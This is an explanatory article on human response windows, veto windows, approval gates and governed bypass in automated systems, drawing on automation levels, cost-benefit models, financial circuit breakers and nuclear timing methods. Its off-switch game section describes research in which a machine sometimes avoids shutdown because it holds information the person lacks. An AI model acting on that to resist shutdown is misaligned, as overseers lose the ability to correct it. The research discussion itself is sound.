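# Human response windows and governed bypass in high-stakes automated decision systems

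## What a human response window is

A human response window is the time between notice of an automated system's proposed action and the action taking effect, during which a person can stop or change it. Payment companies, hospitals, control rooms, armed forces and firms that run software agents all have to decide whether to provide one, because they use systems that can act without waiting for an instruction. A bypass occurs when an action takes effect without the window that normally applies, or with a shorter one. It is a governed bypass if the organisation decided in advance what justifies it, who can authorise it, what limits apply, and how it will be recorded and reviewed. Neither "human response window" nor "governed bypass" has a settled use, and both are descriptive labels for arrangements that different fields know by other names.

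### The parts of a window

Suppose a payment company runs software that looks for fraud in the accounts of online shops. At 10:00 the software flags one shop and schedules its account for suspension at 10:30. A reviewer on duty gets a message with the reasons and a button marked "cancel". The account stays open if she presses the button, but if she does nothing, the shop can't take payments from 10:30 onwards.

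The suspension is the proposed action and the message is the notice. The reviewer is the person with the power to stop the suspension, so a colleague who sees the same message but can't stop it is not a reviewer. The default on expiry is what the system does if the window closes without an answer, which in this case is to suspend the account. The record is what the company keeps of the episode: when the message reached the reviewer, what it contained, what she did and when the account was suspended.

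The screen shows half an hour, but the reviewer may well have less time than that. Suppose a message sent at 10:00 takes three minutes to arrive, and the software compiles its final list of suspensions at 10:28 and ignores any later cancellation. Then 10:28 is the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the system no longer prevents the effect. The time available runs from notice to the point of no return, which here is 25 minutes, from 10:03 to 10:28. The time required is what the reviewer needs to notice the message, understand the case, decide and act. If that is 15 minutes, she can use the window. If she is busy with another case until 10:20 and then needs ten minutes for this one, she presses the button at 10:30, two minutes too late, even though the screen was still counting down after 10:28.

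The point of no return also depends on which effect one wants to prevent. The suspension is never final, because the company can lift it at noon, but the shop cannot recover the sales it lost in the meantime.

This design uses a veto window, after which the action goes ahead unless a person has said no. The company could instead have used an approval gate, where nothing happens unless a person says yes. The reviewer might hardly notice which one she is working with, since the message and the countdown can be identical. But if she is off sick and nobody covers for her, the account closes under a veto window and stays open under an approval gate.

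If a gang is emptying a shop's balance and the software suspends the account immediately, without the half-hour wait, that is a bypass. It is governed if an existing policy covers this circumstance, specifies who may invoke the bypass, limits how long the immediate suspension can last, and requires a log entry and a later review. If an engineer just set the delay to zero on a busy night, the bypass is ungoverned, even though the shop sees the same result.

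Two other arrangements are closely related to human response windows. A pre-authorised envelope is a class of actions that an accountable person has approved in advance to run without a window, such as suspending accounts that are less than a day old and hold no money. Break-glass access lets someone override a normal restriction in an emergency and leaves a log for later review, as when a duty engineer uses emergency credentials to close the account herself.

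### The levels of automation

The veto window can be traced to research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share the work of steering remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Full autonomy was not yet possible for such work, and according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank offered levels of automation as a way to get some of its benefits. Their scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to implement, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

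In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later shortened the list to the form that most people now cite. Levels 5, 6 and 7 are the ones that matter for response windows. The table compares the 1978 wording, as given in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), with the 2000 wording, as adapted by Johnson and colleagues.

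| Level | 1978 | 2000 | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Computer selects an action and implements it if human approves" | The computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | The action does not happen |
| 6 | "Computer selects an action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it" | The computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action goes ahead |
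| 7 | "Computer does the whole job and informs human what it did" | The computer "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The action has already happened |

Level 5 is an approval gate, level 6 is a veto window, and level 7 has no window at all.

The exact wording of the levels matters because a loose paraphrase changes what a designer would build. One web summary, posted under the same title as the 2000 paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describes level 5 as the computer acting "if the human does not intervene", which turns the approval gate into a veto window. In its level 6, the computer starts first and the human can veto afterwards, which is closer to an emergency stop. In its level 7, the computer acts if the human fails to respond in time, which is the paper's level 6. If an engineer used that page's level 5 for the account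 software, the system would suspend shops whenever the reviewer was away, even though the managers who asked for level 5 believed that nothing could happen without her.

The wording of level 6 also changed between 1978 and 2000. The 1978 version requires "plenty of time", so a system that gave the human too little time would not be at level 6. The 2000 version requires only "a restricted time", and two seconds would be enough to meet it. Neither version includes a number or a method for finding one. Anyone who claims that a system meets level 6 ought to say which wording they mean, since a window too short for any person to use still qualifies under the later one.

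The original table broke each level into elements such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that it had no element for stopping the action, although level 6 requires one. They attributed the oversight to the simplification that a scale of levels encourages. In the account case, the equivalent would be a message with a countdown but no button to stop the action.

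Designers often apply the scale to whole systems, but the 1978 table was meant to cover decision making only "for a single elemental decisive step". A chain of decisions needs a separate level for each step. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a mission in which an aircraft flies over a target and photographs it. The automation might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, only recommend how to take the photograph, and just report the last stage. The question of whether a human is in the loop therefore has to be asked about each action rather than about the whole system.

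Miller also replaces the numbers with named kinds of authority, three of which correspond closely to levels 5 to 7. Under "approval", the automation may not proceed until the supervisor has accepted a plan. Under "override", it may proceed unless or until the supervisor intervenes. Under "inform", it notifies the supervisor, who cannot intervene. An override might include an agreed lag during which the automation has to wait. This lag gives the supervisor a veto window; without it, the supervisor has to stop an action already under way. Miller acknowledges that even with a lag, the human may not intervene in time, or the intervention may leave the system unstable.

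A time limit alone does not determine which kind of window a system has. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which still sorts systems by the ten levels, describes a program that groups documents by topic. The program proposes to merge or split groups and gives the user some time to accept or decline. It makes the change if the user clicks "accept", so the review classes it among systems that act on human approval, and it is an approval gate despite the time limit.

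The ten levels have drawn much criticism. Tsamados and colleagues note that there is no proper guidance on applying them in different settings, and that even their original authors now think less of them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues for a high degree of both. The account software is a reasonable example. It does all the detecting, choosing and scheduling, but the reviewer still has real control if she can use the window.

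Parasuraman and colleagues split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. A response window sits between the decision and its execution. Levels 5, 6 and 7 are still useful for describing what happens at that point, but they are a poor guide to how safe the whole system is.

An approval gate does not necessarily protect people, even though it ranks below a veto window on the scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, reduced the ten levels to five for weapons. At his level 3, a program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack; at level 4, the human has "restricted time to veto". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, judges both unacceptable. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* cite an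 experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The guidelines attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They argue that the short time to veto at level 4 would reinforce this bias and leave no room for doubt. The evidence against the approval gate comes from one demanding military task and may not apply to a fraud desk, but it does show that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person has thought about the decision.

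### Emergency stops, appeals and silent delays

An emergency stop interrupts an action that is already running. If the payment software is suspending four thousand shops one after another and somebody halts it at 10:45, the stop spares the shops still in the queue but comes too late for those already suspended. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an intervention, which changes it temporarily and lets it resume. A driver who pauses automatic parking until a group of small children has gone by is intervening in this sense. However, she is acting on a manoeuvre in progress, so there need not have been a response window before it began.

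Another of Herrmann's examples does contain a window. An AI component in a warehouse system decides to reorder goods, and a second system or a clerk will place the order. Herrmann argues that a human decision-maker must be able to review the order and adjust its timing or quantity before it is placed. This lets the person change the action instead of cancelling it, which a yes-or-no button would not allow.

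An appeal begins after a decision has taken effect. The shopkeeper finds her account closed, writes to the company and perhaps gets it back the next day. The person harmed usually has to start the process, and she bears the loss while she waits. An appeal may well be more thorough than a 25-minute review, and a company can offer both, but an appeal cannot prevent the first loss. Herrmann mentions AI-assisted systems for identifying welfare fraud whose findings automatically trigger consequences, with no chance for a human decision-maker to intervene. Someone whom such a system wrongly identifies can only contest the result afterwards.

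A delay inside the software is the easiest thing to mistake for a human response window. The software might hold every suspension for half an hour because it processes them in batches or is waiting for more data. This delay is as long as the reviewer's window and may look the same on a diagram of the system, but if nobody is notified, nobody can use the time to respond. The company could turn the delay into a window by notifying someone with the authority to intervene and giving them a button to do so.

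### What other fields call it

Different fields have different names for these arrangements, and the intervals they describe do not all start or end at the same point. "Veto time" comes from research on levels of automation and means the interval in a veto window. "Operator response time" is used in control rooms, usually for how long an operator takes to act on an alarm, so it is related to the time required rather than to the window. "Advance notice" is a term from law and administration. It often goes to the person whom the decision will affect so that she can object, though she may have no power to stop the decision herself.

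In research on automated driving, a "takeover request" is the alert a car gives when conditions exceed what its system can handle and the driver has to resume control. The time pressure is much the same as in a veto window, but the car is handing a task back to the driver rather than proposing an action for her to cancel. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* warns that an alert early enough for the driver to react does not guarantee a safe takeover.

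Computer security has a closer equivalent. NHIMG's *Oversight latency window*, an entry from a trade publisher on machine identities, defines the term as the brief interval between an AI agent's decision to act and the last moment a person can stop it, though it notes that definitions vary across vendors. NHIMG measures from the agent's decision, which would be 10:00 in the account case, whereas a human response window opens only with notice, at 10:03. That three-minute difference hardly matters to a fraud desk, but if an agent can finish a transaction in seconds, a delay in the notice could use up the entire interval.

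The nearest established terms for bypass are "break-glass access", common in hospital records and computer administration, and "audited override", in which a person sets a control aside and the system logs the action so an auditor can examine it. Both leave a record, but neither term implies that anyone set the grounds beforehand or will ever read the log. Both also describe a person overriding a restriction, whereas in a bypass the software itself may act early, under a rule that someone approved months before.

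## Why wait before an automated action

Making an automated system wait for a person delays every action but prevents harm only occasionally. In the payment company's case, most of the shops that the software flags are fraudulent, and the half hour before suspension gives the fraudsters longer to take money. The wait is worthwhile if the reviewer prevents more harm by catching the software's mistakes than the delay and her own mistakes cause.

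### A cost-benefit inequality

This comparison can take the form of an inequality. On average, waiting pays when

p·q·H > (1 − p)·r·B + c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, q is the chance that a person catches a wrong action in time, and H is the harm she prevents by catching it. The chance that she stops a correct action is r, and B is the benefit lost when she does. The last term, c, is the average loss from the delay, which applies to every action, right or wrong.

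Some made-up figures show how it works. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of the shops it flags, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. Suspending an honest shop does $50,000 of harm. She also cancels 5% of the correct suspensions by mistake, and each of these lets through $2,000 of fraud. The delay costs $150 per shop on average, mostly in money that thieves take during the half hour. Over 10,000 flagged shops, the window has these effects:

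| Case | Shops | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, reviewer cancels | 120 | Saves $6,000,000 |
| Software wrong, reviewer misses it | 80 | None |
| Software right, reviewer cancels by mistake | 490 | Loses $980,000 |
| Software right, reviewer lets it proceed | 9,310 | None |
| Cost of delay | All 10,000 | Loses $1,500,000 |

The net gain is $3,520,000, or $352 per shop. The window saves money even though about four in five of the reviewer's cancellations are mistakes, because a wrongful suspension does 25 times as much harm as a missed fraud. The window would break even if the delay cost $502 per shop instead of $150. At $900, it would lose $398 per shop.

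With these figures, the gain depends much more on p, q and H than on r and B. Halving any one of the first three cuts it to about $50, while doubling r or B still leaves $254. The window is worth having only if the reviewer catches at least a quarter of the software's errors, which depends partly on how much time she gets. Better software makes the window less valuable, and once fewer than about 0.8% of its suspensions are wrong, waiting costs more than it saves, unless the remaining errors are more harmful.

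The basic economic argument for a bypass is that the average cost of delay can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the delay costs nothing for nine shops out of ten, and $1,500 for the tenth, where a theft is under way. The average is still $150, but waiting gains $502 on each of the nine and loses $998 on the tenth. If the software could identify the tenth shop and suspend it immediately, the average gain would rise from $352 to about $452.

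The inequality also leaves out the option of not acting at all. If the software were wrong 5% of the time, suspending shops without review would lose $600 per shop on average, so the company would do better to switch the software off. The inequality would put the gain from waiting at $1,255, but the company could get $600 of that without hiring a reviewer.

The result also depends on whose losses count. The honest shopkeeper bears most of H, while the company bears most of B and c, so a company that counted only its own losses might find that the window is never worthwhile. The law has its own ways of balancing delay against error. H is also hard to estimate, because prevented harms seldom show up in the data.

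### Irreversibility

H counts only the harm that waiting can prevent and a later correction can't undo. Suppose the payment company introduced a fast appeals process that reinstated honest shops and compensated them for 80% of their losses. H would fall from $50,000 to $10,000, and the window would now lose $128 per shop, even though the software made as many errors as before and the reviewer caught as many of them. Irreversibility is therefore the main reason to wait, and when a mistake is easy to undo, it's usually better to act and correct it afterwards.

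Few actions are completely irreversible, so it helps to consider the cost of reversing them. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself. They argue that AI systems should not be authorized to carry out such decisions alone, which would amount to an approval gate for each one. The inequality is more permissive because it allows immediate action when the cost of delay is high enough.

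Shu and Wei also point out that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk. If each action has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in N independent actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a one in 10,000 chance per action, that probability reaches about 63% after 10,000 actions. An organisation that could not survive one such loss therefore shouldn't rely on the average gain per action. The formula holds only if errors are independent, but a faulty software update might produce thousands at once. Shu and Wei also offer no data to calibrate their model.

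Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a gang empties an account during the half hour, the company may never recover the money. The term c in the inequality includes this loss, so knowing that an action can't be undone isn't enough to decide whether to wait. One must also check whether losses from the delay can be undone.

### The option value of delay

Economists studied the value of waiting long before anyone applied it to software. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when the development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Someone who preserves the land today can still develop it next year. As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation has an additional value, known as quasi-option value, when people will learn more in the meantime,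 and this strengthens the case for postponing the development.

A hypothetical dam would bring a net benefit of $100 million if the valley is ordinary, and a net loss of $80 million if it contains something irreplaceable. If the two are equally likely, building now is worth $10 million on average, so a simple calculation favours building. But if a one-year survey would settle the question, the owners could wait and build only if the valley was ordinary, which is worth $50 million on average. Waiting gains them $40 million, minus whatever they lose by not having the dam for a year. If they could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, they would gain nothing by waiting, because they could build now and demolish it if the survey went badly. The calculation uses only averages, so it doesn't assume that the owners are especially cautious.

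According to the OECD, the option-value argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The opportunity to learn is the easiest to overlook in a response window. A delay has no option value if nobody looks at the case. A reviewer who sees only the data the software has already used may not learn much either, but she might if she phones the shopkeeper.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead, which Hanemann calls "independent learning". Automated decisions often don't fit this model. Suspending a shop for ten minutes and seeing whether the owner complains could reveal more than reading her file for half an hour, and in that case the chance to learn is a reason to act. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that the option value can't exceed the value of information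 in the decision as a whole, and that some of the conclusions change if one can develop part of the land. The payment company could similarly take partial action by blocking withdrawals while letting the shop keep taking payments, which would protect most of the money without closing an honest business.

### The off-switch game

A second theoretical argument concerns the value of a person's judgement to a machine meant to serve her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person what it proposes and wait for her answer. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to maximise the value to her, but it has only a probability distribution for U.

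If she always decides correctly, she permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives in this case, and that it is strictly better if the robot's distribution over U includes both positive and negative values. The information comes from the person's choice rather than arriving with time, as it does in the option-value argument.

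When the robot would otherwise act, this result is the cost-benefit inequality with an ideal reviewer and no loss from delay (q = 1, r = 0, c = 0). The gain is then p·H, the chance of a bad action multiplied by the harm it would do. Waiting loses nothing in the game because the robot's action is worth the same after the person approves it as it would have been immediately.

The result weakens once the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since the car's task is clear and the child is unlikely to understand any fault. If the robot is certain of the value of its action, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. If it is uncertain, waiting can still be better, depending on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the person is.

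They make this precise for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, E denotes an average over the robot's distribution, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what her interventions would cost if they were random, like lightning striking the robot. The first term is the benefit of her interventions being related to the quality of the action.

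The payment figures don't follow a normal distribution, but the gain divides in the same way. A suspension without review is worth $960 on average, and the reviewer cancels 6.1% of suspensions. If she chose which ones to cancel at random, she would lose the company about $59 per flagged shop, even if the delay cost nothing. Her ability to tell good suspensions from bad ones is worth about $561, which leaves the gain of $502 before subtracting the cost of delay.

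Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent a machine's real uncertainty accurately. They reject making machines as uncertain as possible so that they always defer, because a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For the fraud software, accurate uncertainty means that decisions scored at 99% confidence should be correct 99% of the time. If they are correct only 90% of the time, a rule that skips the window for high scores will skip it in many cases that needed a reviewer.

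Later versions of the game drop some of the original assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the person is imperfectly rational, deferring is worthwhile only if the machine is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the machine information that the person lacks. Even if she is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, because she would be deciding without the relevant facts. Allowing limited communication between the two can even make the machine defer less.

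*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the costs that the original left out, one for the machine asking and another for the person investigating. It also identifies a problem with asking about everything. If the machine asks only when something looks wrong, the person can infer that from the request. If it asks in good and bad cases alike, she learns nothing from being asked. Asking and checking still have costs, and if she decides to stop without knowing more, she may also shut down a good proposal. A fraud desk that receives every suspension, including routine ones, has the same problem.

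The machine in the game works out for itself whether to defer, which most automated systems don't do. The payment company decides whether there will be a window. The mathematics still applies to the company's choice, but it doesn't guarantee that a real system would keep the window if it could remove it.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A five-second trading pause appeared to help during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes the sequence. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares, without regard to price or time. Buyers became scarce and the price fell faster. At 2:45:28, software at the exchange, which CME Group owns, paused E-mini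 trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

The exchange calls this mechanism stop logic. It interrupts cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), CME Group argued that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally. In its testimony on the crash, CME Group also compared the E-mini with the share market, which had no such mechanism. The two had moved almost together until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling and shares continued their steep decline.

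That comparison is suggestive, but CME Group was defending its own mechanism, and the two markets differed in other ways. The gap between buying and selling prices in the E-mini soon recovered, but far fewer orders were waiting than before, according to FIA's futures industry report *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds could be too short after a major news event. A longer halt, of two minutes, had already failed to stop a fall in S&P 500 futures on the same exchange in August 1990. Prices kept falling when trading resumed and almost reached the next limit before they rallied, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Exchange Halted by 'Circuit Breaker'* (1990).

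The 2010 pause was not a human response window, because software started and ended it, it applied to the whole E-mini market, and no reviewer examined a proposed trade and vetoed it. Traders could cancel their own orders, but five seconds gave them very little time to understand a crash, and trading programs could react much faster. The episode therefore cannot be used to estimate q, the chance that a person catches a mistake. At most, it supports the claim that a brief interruption can stop automated actions from setting one another off.

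### China's circuit breaker

China's experience in January 2016 suggests the opposite. New rules took effect on 1 January. They halted the stock market for 15 minutes if an index of large Chinese companies moved by 5%, and closed it for the day if the index moved by 7% (China Daily, 2016). On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 7% by 13:33 and trading ended, according to a notice from Hong Kong's exchange operator (HKEX, *關於實施指數熔斷的公告*, 2016).

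The next morning, the securities regulator's spokesman defended the mechanism in a statement reprinted in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). He argued that the halt gave investors a cooling-off period and reduced hasty decisions. The reasoning for a response window is much the same. Two days later the market fell 5% by about 9:42. It reopened after the 15-minute halt and took only two more minutes to reach 7%, as the journalist 唐 (2016) reported. The exchanges needed time to calculate the index and stop trading, so some trades still went through and the actual falls were 5.38% and 7.21%.

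The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the mechanism was the main cause of the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts complained that the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

The usual explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before trading stops, and their selling triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker and finds that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold. Its empirical analysis supports the model. The evidence from China is mixed. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude that the halts of 4 and 7 January failed to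 stabilise the market and increased volatility, but *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, which also uses intraday data, finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The rule operated for only four days, so it's hard to separate its effect from that of a market that was already falling.

No person reviewed individual trades in China either, so the case can't show that human review fails. It does suggest that c may change once people know about a delay. If fraudsters learn that the payment company always waits half an hour, they can plan to empty each account within that time. The $150 average, measured before the fraudsters knew, would then be too low. If the true average rose above $502, the window would do more harm than good.

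## How long the window must be

A window is useless if it closes before the reviewer can finish. The most developed method of checking its length comes from nuclear power, where analysts have to show that operators could complete an emergency action before the plant suffers damage. The time available must exceed the time required by some margin.

### Time available and time required

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, set out the timeline in NUREG-1921 (2012), its guidelines on how operators respond to fires. The clock starts with the event itself, usually the moment the reactor trips. It stops when the operators' action would no longer help, typically because the core or some other component has suffered irreversible damage. Engineers calculate this interval, the "system time window", from the physics of the plant, and its end is the point of no return. Analysts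 then subtract the delay before the operators acknowledge an alarm or other cue:

time available = system time window − delay

The time required has two parts:

time required = cognition time + execution time

Cognition means detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do. Execution includes walking to the equipment, collecting tools, putting on protective clothing and turning a valve. The action is feasible if the time required is less than the time available.

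At the payment company's fraud desk, execution is one press of a button, so almost all the time required is for cognition, which is easy to underestimate. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for nuclear risk analysts, says that analysts should count the time people need to read the indicators, gather and process information, consult each other and get any permission, as well as the moment of choice. If the reviewer has to ask a manager before she cancels a suspension, the wait for the manager's reply is part of the time required. IDHEAS-ECA, a method that the NRC published in 2022, keeps the same timeline but adds time for coordination when an action needs more than one team.

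The margin is the spare time as a percentage of the time required:

margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required × 100%

The fraud reviewer has 25 minutes from notice and needs 15, so she has ten minutes to spare, a margin of 67%. If five of the 15 minutes she needs pass before she opens the message, the NRC's method subtracts them from both figures. That leaves 20 minutes available and 10 required, a margin of 100%, although she still has ten minutes to spare. A company that uses a margin from nuclear guidance therefore also has to use the guidance's definitions of available and required time.

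### How much margin

The time required varies from person to person, and the NRC advises analysts to collect a range of times as well as an average, especially when time is short. Its example is a valve that the quickest operators can align in 15 to 20 minutes and that all 65 crews aligned within 35, so 35 is the figure to use. With 25 minutes available, an analyst who used 20 would report a margin of 25% for an action that some crews could not finish in time. Precision matters less when there is plenty of time. If damage would occur after six hours and the cue comes at 90 minutes, the operators have four and a half hours, and a rough upper limit on the time to align the valve is enough.

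Even a careful rehearsal tends to give times that are too short. In NUREG-1852 (2007), on actions that operators take outside the control room after a fire, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew can show that an action is feasible by completing it in time during a demonstration. To call it reliable, analysts must also allow for whatever the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, noise, or people getting in each other's way. They must also allow for operators starting from the far side of the plant, slower crews, and time to correct mistakes. A fraud desk's rehearsal would similarly leave out a broken database, a shopkeeper who doesn't answer her phone, and a reviewer in the fourth hour of a night shift.

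The NRC once considered requiring a fixed time allowance to cover these uncertainties. In 2004, after finding no suitable data, it convened a panel of experts. Their estimates suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would be reasonable, so an action demonstrated in 15 minutes would need 30. The NRC later abandoned the proposed rule. It published the exercise only to illustrate the reasoning, and warned that analysts shouldn't always apply a factor of two. That factor is an informed guess about fires in nuclear plants, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a fraud desk.

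If an action fails the test, the plant can divide the work among more people, keep the equipment closer to where it will be used, or replace the manual action with fire barriers or automatic suppression. The payment company could similarly hire reviewers, put the evidence in the message, or block withdrawals immediately so that the suspension itself can wait longer. Some actions are too fast for any person to handle, regardless of staffing.

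SPAR-H, the method that Whaley and colleagues explain, converts the margin into a probability of error. Analysts start with a 1% chance that operators will get the diagnosis wrong, then multiply it by a factor for the time available. With every other condition normal, the levels for diagnosis work out as follows:

| Time available | Margin | Multiplier | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | None | 100% |
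| Barely adequate | Zero | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal | Small | 1 | 1% |
| Extra | Less than the time required | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive | More than the time required | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The top two levels also require more than 30 minutes, so the reviewer's 25 minutes could not count as better than nominal. The sharp steps in the table are artificial. Whaley and colleagues concede that nobody can draw a firm line between nominal, extra and expansive time, and they caution against precise estimates that push a case over a threshold, where a few minutes would change the result tenfold. The multipliers come from an older handbook whose data are obscure. They are useful for ranking risks within a nuclear plant, but a company shouldn't quote "0.1%" as its reviewers' error rate.

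### The time-reliability formula

A second approach treats the response time as a distribution. If M is the median response time, by which half of all responses have arrived, the probability that nobody has responded by time T is

1 − Φ(ln(T/M)/σ)

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. The formula assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, with σ measuring its spread. Most response times are then fairly short, but a few are much longer, because there is a limit to how fast people can respond but they can take a very long time. Nuclear analysts use the formula in a model called HCR/ORE, one of the methods covered in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*.

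If the median response time is 60 seconds and σ is 0.7, about 16% of responses are still missing after 120 seconds. At that point T/M is 2, and its natural logarithm, 0.69, divided by 0.7 is 0.99. About 84% of a bell curve lies below that value. The table adds a narrower and a wider spread around the same median.

| Window | No response, σ = 0.4 | No response, σ = 0.7 | No response, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
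| 60 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 s | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| 180 s | 0.3% | 6% | 14% |
| 300 s | Under 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

An average response time is therefore a bad choice of window. If the designers use the median, half the responses come too late. When σ is 0.7, the mean is a little longer, at 77 seconds, because a few very slow responses pull it up. A 77-second window would still miss 36% of responses. To miss only 1%, the window has to be about five times the median. Two teams with the same median can also need very different windows. After three minutes, 0.3% of responses are still outstanding with the narrow spread, compared with 14% with the wide one.

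The formula also casts doubt on the simpler rules. If a demonstration shows how long a typical crew takes, a window twice that long is too short for 16% of crews when σ is 0.7, but for only 1% when σ is 0.3. The experts' factor of two therefore works for crews who all take about the same time. SPAR-H gives a 10% chance of error when the margin is zero, but a window equal to the median response time is too short half the time. The chance of error at zero margin depends heavily on whether the "time required" describes a quick, average or slow operator.

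The formula suits trained control-room crews who are on duty, watching for an alarm, and following a written procedure when it sounds. A fraud-desk reviewer is in a similar position if reviewing suspensions is her main job, but an office worker who gets an approval request between meetings is not.

The formula implies that everyone responds eventually, but in an ordinary office some messages go to a person on holiday or into a spam folder. If 5% of notices never reach anyone, then even with a median of 60 seconds and a σ of 0.7, a five-minute window misses 6% of cases, and extending the window cannot bring that figure below 5%. The remedy for those cases is to send the notice to a second person as well.

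The formula also counts any response as a success, even a wrong one, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" after two seconds without reading the case improves the curve. Review quality needs to be measured separately.

Estimates of M and σ taken from a system's own logs can be misleading. Suppose a company sets its window at 60 seconds, which happens to be the true median, and logs only the responses that arrive in time. The median of the logged times will be about 37 seconds, so managers may conclude that the window is generous when half of all responses miss it. To avoid this error, managers need to let some reviewers finish after the deadline and record how long they took. The NRC prefers to get cognition times by observing crews in a simulator. The human factors design standard (2003) of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires automated systems in general to be tested with representative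 users in a realistic setting. Either method would give a company better figures than a formula that uses another organization's σ.

### When a longer window stops paying

A very long window would reduce the number of late responses, but every extra minute adds to the cost of delay. The earlier cost figures give a rough idea of the best length. The reviewer's work was worth $502 per flagged shop before subtracting the cost of delay. This example assumes that a review finished in time is worth that amount and a late one is worth nothing. Delay costs $5 a minute, or $150 for half an hour. Half of all reviews finish within ten minutes of notice, σ is 0.7, and the slow message and early cut-off take up five minutes of every wait.

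| Time available | Reviews finished in time | Value of reviews | Cost of delay | Net gain per shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 50% | $251 | $75 | $176 |
| 15 min | 72% | $361 | $100 | $261 |
| 25 min | 90% | $454 | $150 | $304 |
| 40 min | 98% | $490 | $225 | $265 |
| 60 min | 99.5% | $499 | $325 | $174 |

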